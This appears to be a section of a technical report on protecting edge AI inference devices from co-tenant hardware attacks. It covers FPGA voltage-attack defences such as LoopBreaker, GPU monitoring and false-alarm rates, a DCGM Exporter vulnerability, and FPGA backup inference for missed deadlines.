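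The clock also has to stop before the voltage disturbance crashes the board. In *LoopBreaker*, Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues found that realistic attacks took at least 12 to 26 µs to succeed on a ZCU102, a development board with a Zynq chip. An average response of 9.95 µs would be fast enough, but Provelengios and colleagues guarantee only a response within 21 µs, which could be too late for the fastest attacks. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different boards. Very short bursts of activity may escape detection. Even when the system prevents a crash, neighbouring circuits may already have produced errors.

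Stopping the hostile circuit also makes the current fall suddenly, so the last term of the voltage formula changes sign and the voltage rises above its normal level. If the current falls as fast as it rose, this rise is about as large as the original inductive drop. The rise did not crash the Stratix 10 board in any of the 1,000 trials, but on a board whose regulator shuts down when the voltage is too high, it could cause the failure the operator is trying to prevent. In some of the LoopBreaker tests, the board crashed only after the attack had stopped. The researchers do not explain why, but a voltage rise is one possibility. The operator could shut down a region in stages to reduce the rise, but this would take longer.

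A false alarm stops an innocent user's circuit. The system checks each region every 5 µs, or about 17 billion times a day. If one check in a billion gave a false alarm, the system would cut the region's clock about 17 times a day. An AI accelerator could be especially likely to trigger false alarms, because it may start thousands of multipliers at once.

Provelengios and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. The LoopBreaker tests produced no false alarms with one harmless workload, a set of ten circuits that compressed and decompressed images, but this is weak evidence about other designs. Waiting for several low readings in a row would reduce false alarms, but each additional reading would delay the response by 5 µs.

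A circuit keeps the data in its registers when its clock stops, so the operator may be able to resume the circuit after a false alarm, but the model gives no results until then.

### Disabling a region's connections

LoopBreaker can also stop self-oscillating circuits by using the FPGA's reconfiguration mechanism to disconnect the wiring inside a region, which breaks the loops that keep them switching. On the ZCU102, this took about 1.5 µs from the start of the attack. Overwriting the hostile design with an empty one took 200 µs, which was usually too slow.

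The table shows how often attacks crashed the board when the attacker already knew the most damaging way to vary the load, which is the worst case for the defender. Each result comes from 20 runs.

| Hostile circuit | Share of the chip | No defence | Overwriting the design | LoopBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect before loading | 7.5–22.5% | 40–100% | 0–100% | 0% |
| Easy to detect before loading | 30–45% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
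| Harder to detect before loading | 25.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harder to detect before loading | 30–45% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

LoopBreaker failed only against large circuits that a design check should catch, so the two defences complement each other. Limiting the size of each region would also help.

LoopBreaker was much less effective at preventing wrong results. In the worst case, all but the smallest attacks caused errors in a neighbouring circuit in every run, with or without LoopBreaker. These errors appeared before any defence could act. But the voltage sensor detected every attack that caused errors, so the device could discard the affected frame and process it again.

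LoopBreaker can disconnect the attacker's region only once that region has been identified, which Nassar and colleagues left to other methods, such as Provelengios and colleagues' sensors. On an older family of Xilinx chips, using LoopBreaker also prevents the operator from loading any new design until the whole FPGA has been reconfigured, which interrupts every user.

### Several small tenants

Small regions limit what one tenant can do, but an attacker may control several. In the 2024 study, Nassar and colleagues tested this on a ZCU102 protected by LoopBreaker. A single small hostile tenant never succeeded. Two acting at the same moment succeeded more than 90% of the time in most combinations, even though LoopBreaker was already aimed at one of them. Two acting without coordination succeeded at most 30% of the time.

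LoopBreaker could not stop both at once because the chip allows only one reconfiguration port to be active at a time. Disconnecting several regions in parallel would require a change from the manufacturer. Another possible defence is to disrupt the hidden signals the tenants use to coordinate, but the researchers did not test this.

In a cloud, the attacker's tenants must first be placed on the same FPGA. The researchers estimated the odds from usage records for AMD's research cluster, assuming that five users shared each FPGA. Two hostile tenants shared a chip with a victim about 70% of the time, and four did so about 30%. At an edge site with only one shared FPGA, all the tenants are already on the same chip, but the operator may know every customer and can limit each one to a single region. An FPGA that serves as a backup for a late GPU is better left unshared, because a crash could remove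 the backup just when the device needs it.

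## Can monitoring detect the attack in time?

Pausing a hostile program, cutting the clock to an FPGA region or switching to a backup helps only if something detects the attack first. The time available ranges from tens of microseconds for an attack on an FPGA's power supply to minutes for a heat attack. A monitor has to detect the attack within that time without raising the alarm whenever the device is merely busy.

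### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | What it reveals | Access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application measures: frame rate, latency, deadline misses | Whether results are late, whatever the cause | The application's own records | The cause, and harm that doesn't delay results |
| Device readings: memory, utilisation, power, temperature, clock | Which resource is short | The chip maker's monitoring software | Very brief events, and attacks that use little of any resource |
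| Hardware performance counters | Changes in how a kernel runs | Profiling rights, which operators often disable | Changes in very short kernels, and problems outside the GPU |
| External sensing of power or magnetic fields | Activity that the device's software may hide | A sensor next to the device | Attacks that draw power much as ordinary work does |

Application measures are the easiest to collect. Puspa and Chowdhury relied on frame rate because an application in the field usually has no view of the GPU's internals. In their roadside test, frame rate fell to about a quarter of normal. The operator should measure the whole path from camera to final output, since a tracker on the CPU can fail while the neural network stays on time. A missing report must trigger an alarm, because a crashed program sends no reports.

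Device readings help find the cause. A falling clock suggests heat or a power limit, and shrinking free memory suggests a memory attack. On a Jetson, NVIDIA's tegrastats tool provides many of these readings. Chen, Chen and colleagues used it in *Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption* to read processor load, memory load, temperatures and CPU clock speed in less than a millisecond. But Puspa and Chowdhury note that security policies, driver limits and integration work often prevent continuous GPU monitoring on deployed systems. Power and memory readings could also look normal during the load/store-unit attack, which needs only one warp.

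Hardware performance counters are circuits that count events inside a chip, such as instructions executed or reads from memory. CPU counters don't measure what a GPU kernel is doing, so the operator needs the GPU's own counters. Operators often disable access to these because a hostile program can use them to learn about another program's work.

An external sensor would keep working even if an attacker controlled all the software on the device. Researchers have used magnetic signals to detect illicit cryptocurrency mining on GPUs, for example. These signals are hard to interpret, however, because thousands of GPU threads run at once and their effects overlap. Puspa and Chowdhury consider such sensors impractical in roadside units and vehicles because they are expensive, sensitive to their surroundings and hard to install.

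None of these methods is likely to catch an FPGA voltage attack before it does harm. Catching one in time requires sensors on the chip itself, such as the ones Provelengios and colleagues read every 5 µs.

### Telling an attack from a busy day

GPU utilisation reached nearly 100% in the roadside test, but it could do the same at rush hour if the device handled more cameras. Comparing utilisation with the amount of work completed is more informative:

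GPU time per frame = utilisation ÷ frames per second

Suppose the GPU is normally 60% busy at 119 frames per second, which is 5 ms of GPU time per frame. On a busy day it might be 95% busy at 190 frames per second, which is still 5 ms per frame. When a competing program is running, the GPU is 100% busy but completes only 31 frames per second, or 32 ms per frame. Something else is probably using the GPU, because the frames have not become six times harder to process.

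This works for a detector that does the same calculations on every frame. The operator has to correct for clock speed, because a clock 20% slower makes arithmetic take 25% longer. A tracker's work grows with the number of objects, so the operator can instead check whether the number of tracks is plausible for the location. An attack like SlowTrack pushes that number far above what a typical junction would produce.

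### Comparing counters with a known-good run

A more detailed check compares the model's behaviour with a recording of a normal run. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, built such a system for NVIDIA GPUs. It works in five steps:

1. The operator runs the model's kernels under safe conditions and records the GPU's counters over time.
2. The operator adds a tiny marker kernel before and after each kernel. The marker causes a spike in a counter that ordinary kernels rarely affect.
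3. During normal service, a CPU thread repeatedly reads a small set of counters. The spikes divide the readings into segments, one for each kernel.
4. The software compares each segment with the recording, allowing for shifts in time. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match.
5. Four mismatches in a row raise the alarm.

In tests on a desktop RTX 4060, ShadowScope detected a slow-down attack in every run of seven standard GPU benchmarks. The attack abuses a protective feature of memory chips to make parts of memory briefly unavailable, and earlier work found that it could slow other programs by up to 4.8 times. ShadowScope also raised false alarms in 4% of normal runs on average. The rate was highest, at 12%, for a compression program whose kernels were too short for the counters to sample well.

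Those rates are too high for continuous use at the edge. If 4% of frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera triggered a false alarm, the device would raise more than one every second. The slow-down test also included no neural networks. The researchers tested four on a V100, a data-centre GPU, but against an attack that skips parts of the model. The system detected 95% of those attacks on average, with false alarms in 2% of normal runs.

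Sharing the GPU makes the comparison harder. An image model's counter traces had an average similarity score of 0.98 when the model ran alone, but 0.90 when a simple, harmless program ran beside it. Almusaddar and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause more false alarms. This weakness matters because co-tenants are one of the main reasons to monitor a GPU.

The profiling software can read counters only for kernels in its own program, so the operator has to build the monitor into the inference service. Reading the counters also slows the GPU, though the study gives no figure for the slowdown.

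To avoid these problems, the researchers designed ShadowScope+, which does the comparison in extra circuits on the GPU. In a simulation of an old desktop GPU with these circuits added, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average and by 9.2% in the worst case, a neural network. The researchers did not test ShadowScope+ against the slow-down attack. An operator would have to wait for a manufacturer to build it.

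### False alarms and delay

Even a much more accurate monitor produces many false alarms if it checks often. One check per second is 86,400 checks a day. If 0.1% of them are wrong,

false alarms per day = 86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86

An operator with 1,000 roadside units would receive about 86,000 alarms a day. If each unit were attacked once a year, roughly one alarm in 31,500 would be real, and staff would soon ignore them all.

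The usual remedy is to wait for several bad readings in a row. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce false alarms to 86,400 × 0.001² a day, or about one every 12 days. But the causes of false alarms, such as a crowd crossing the road or a software update, often last for many seconds, so the last column of the table assumes that half of all false readings are followed by another.

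| Bad readings required | Minimum delay | False alarms per day, independent errors | False alarms per day, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 86 | 86 |
| 2 | 2 s | 0.09 | 43 |
| 5 | 5 s | Almost none | 5 |
| 10 | 10 s | Almost none | 0.2 |

When errors cluster, cutting false alarms to one every six days takes ten readings in a row, which delays detection by ten seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. The three-camera junction from the earlier example, which falls behind by 59 frames per second, would have 590 frames waiting and need another 20 seconds to clear them after the attack stopped. But a ten-second delay hardly matters for a heat attack that takes 15 minutes to slow the chip.

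An attacker can also use shorter bursts to avoid a rule that requires ten bad seconds in a row. A second rule that counts late frames over several minutes would catch many of these bursts but respond more slowly.

Results can be slow even without an attack or a competing program. Chen and colleagues ran an 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-50 on an otherwise idle Jetson AGX Orin. It took 5.1 ms on average, but its slowest run took 12 ms longer than its fastest. An alarm set just above the average would therefore produce frequent false alarms, so operators should base the threshold on the slowest runs in ordinary service.

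### When the monitor is the target

Monitoring software can also be a target of denial-of-service attacks. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads a GPU's temperature, utilisation, memory use, power and errors, and publishes them over the network for other software to collect. Too many simultaneous requests to one of its debugging features could use up the exporter's memory and crash it, and the official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) confirms that an attacker needs no login. NVIDIA published a security bulletin about the flaw on 28 July 2026 and rated its severity 8.2 out of 10.

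*High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes an internet scan that researchers at Lava, the company that reported the flaw, ran between March and May 2026. They found more than 2,000 servers with a publicly accessible exporter that required no login. Together, these servers reported more than 12,000 GPUs. About a quarter of them, roughly 500 servers, also exposed the debugging feature. The researchers first blamed the operators' settings, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official software package.

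These were mostly data-centre machines. Markovic names the B300, H200 and H100, along with two consumer graphics cards, but no Jetson board. The same kind of flaw could do more damage on an edge device. CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency team, warns in *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* that a prolonged attack can destabilise the whole host, and a small board with unified memory has much less spare capacity than a large server.

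NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* (2026) show that version 4.8.2, released in May, turned the debugging feature off by default. Version 4.8.3 strengthened its checks in July, and version 4.8.4 limited simultaneous requests for ordinary readings in September. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists version 4.8.2 as still affected, so operators should install a later version. The exporter has supported logins and encryption since January 2024, but operators have to turn them on.

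The exposed readings can also help an attacker by revealing when a server is busy, which is when Fill and Squeeze takes fewer resources. An operator can reduce both risks by keeping the monitoring service on a private network and capping its memory. The device also needs a simple local check that can start a safe response by itself, in case the attacker crashes the monitor before attacking the model.

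### What to do after an alarm

Detection helps only if the device or its operator acts on it. The most direct response is to stop the suspect process. Since May 2026, NVIDIA's exporter has been able to report GPU use for each process under time-slicing and MIG, which helps identify the process responsible. On an edge device with a fixed set of programs, any other process using the GPU is suspect. If malware has taken over a legitimate application, stopping that process also stops the application's useful work.

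Pausing the process first is less risky than killing it, and it also tests the diagnosis. If the frame rate recovers within a second or two, that process was probably the cause. Pausing prevents the program from launching more kernels, but a kernel already on the GPU keeps running, and one that never finishes has to be killed. Under MPS, killing it can make the other programs hang.

If the operator can't find the culprit, the device can switch to a smaller model. On the Jetson AGX Orin, ResNet-50 took about 16 ms per image and a smaller version, ResNet-18, typically took 6.2 ms. If an attack slowed both fourfold, they would take about 64 and 25 ms, so only the smaller model would keep up with a camera that delivers a frame every 33 ms. The smaller model is less accurate, scoring 70% on a standard image test compared with 76% for ResNet-50. It also has to be in memory already, because loading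 it during an attack could take too long.

A safe mode goes further by changing what the whole system does. Puspa and Chowdhury recommend setting minimum frame rates and maximum delays in advance, and treating a system that fails to meet them as running in a "degraded safety mode". A vehicle might slow down, for instance, and a junction might return to fixed signal timings. This doesn't require knowing who is responsible or whether there is an attack. However, an attacker who can trigger the safe mode at will can still deny people the normal service.

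The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A device can switch models after two late frames and switch back a minute later, so a false alarm does little harm. Killing a process or stopping a vehicle requires stronger evidence.

### Passing late work to an FPGA

Chen and colleagues built a system that reacts within a single frame. It pairs a Jetson AGX Orin with a ZCU102 FPGA board, which waits to take over any inference that looks likely to finish late:

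1. The Jetson's CPU sends each input to both the GPU and the FPGA. The GPU starts work, while the FPGA only stores the input.
2. When the GPU reaches a chosen point in the model, the CPU notes how long it has taken so far.
3. A small statistical model on the CPU predicts the finishing time. For some models, it also uses readings such as processor load and temperature.
4. If the prediction is later than the deadline, the CPU abandons the GPU's attempt and tells the FPGA to run a smaller model on the same input. The signal takes about 0.6 ms.
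5. Otherwise, the FPGA discards the input.

The FPGA is a good backup because its timing is regular. Its fastest and slowest runs of ResNet-50 differed by 0.4 ms over 10,000 images.

Choosing when to check involves a compromise. An early check leaves time for a more accurate backup model, but the prediction is less reliable. These were the options for ResNet-50 with a deadline of 16 ms:

| Time of check | Time left | Backup's running time | Backup's accuracy relative to ResNet-50 |
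|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 ms | 12.7 ms | 11.7 ms | 99% |
| 6.6 ms | 9.4 ms | 4.5 ms | 95% |
| 11.6 ms | 4.4 ms | 2.6 ms | 89% |
| 13.8 ms | 2.2 ms | 0.7 ms | 68% |

The check at 11.6 ms gave the best overall result. The researchers then tested three models separately, with deadlines that each model missed 10% to 20% of the time without the FPGA. A late result adds nothing to the accuracy scores, which are relative to the main model's normal accuracy.

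| Model | Deadline | Misses without FPGA | Misses with FPGA | Accuracy without FPGA | Accuracy with FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image classification | 16 ms | 10% | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Faster R-CNN, object detection | 111 ms | 15% | 1.7% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| PointPillars, 3D detection from laser scans | 180 ms | 20% | 1.0% | 0.80 | 0.96 |

When all three ran at once and shared the FPGA, they missed between 1.4% and 1.7% of their deadlines. The FPGA can run only one backup model at a time, and about 14% of ResNet-50's requests to use it failed because it was busy.

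Methods that used only the GPU did worse in a separate test with three image classifiers. When each classifier got a third of the GPU's SMs through MPS, the smallest was late 63% of the time. When the three took strict turns, the smallest was always on time and the other two were always late.

The FPGA used 12 W while running a backup model, compared with 50 W for the GPU. Chen and colleagues estimate that a suitable FPGA costs at least $100, compared with about $2,000 for the Jetson, although the FPGA board they tested is an expensive development model.

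These tests all involved ordinary competition for the GPU, and a deliberate attack could be harder to handle. If an attack slowed ResNet-50 fourfold, the GPU would not reach the 11.6 ms checkpoint until about 46 ms, long after the deadline. A timer on the FPGA could fix this by starting the backup at 12.5 ms unless the Jetson had already reported good progress. The result would then be ready at about 15 ms, even if the Jetson had crashed.

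An attack could also make every inference late, instead of one in five or ten. The backups for Faster R-CNN and PointPillars take 68 and 34 ms, so together they would need about 80% of the FPGA's time, and many of ResNet-50's requests would fail. An operator who expects attacks would need smaller backup models or a second FPGA. The system also guards only the neural network, so a flood of false objects could still make the tracker late.
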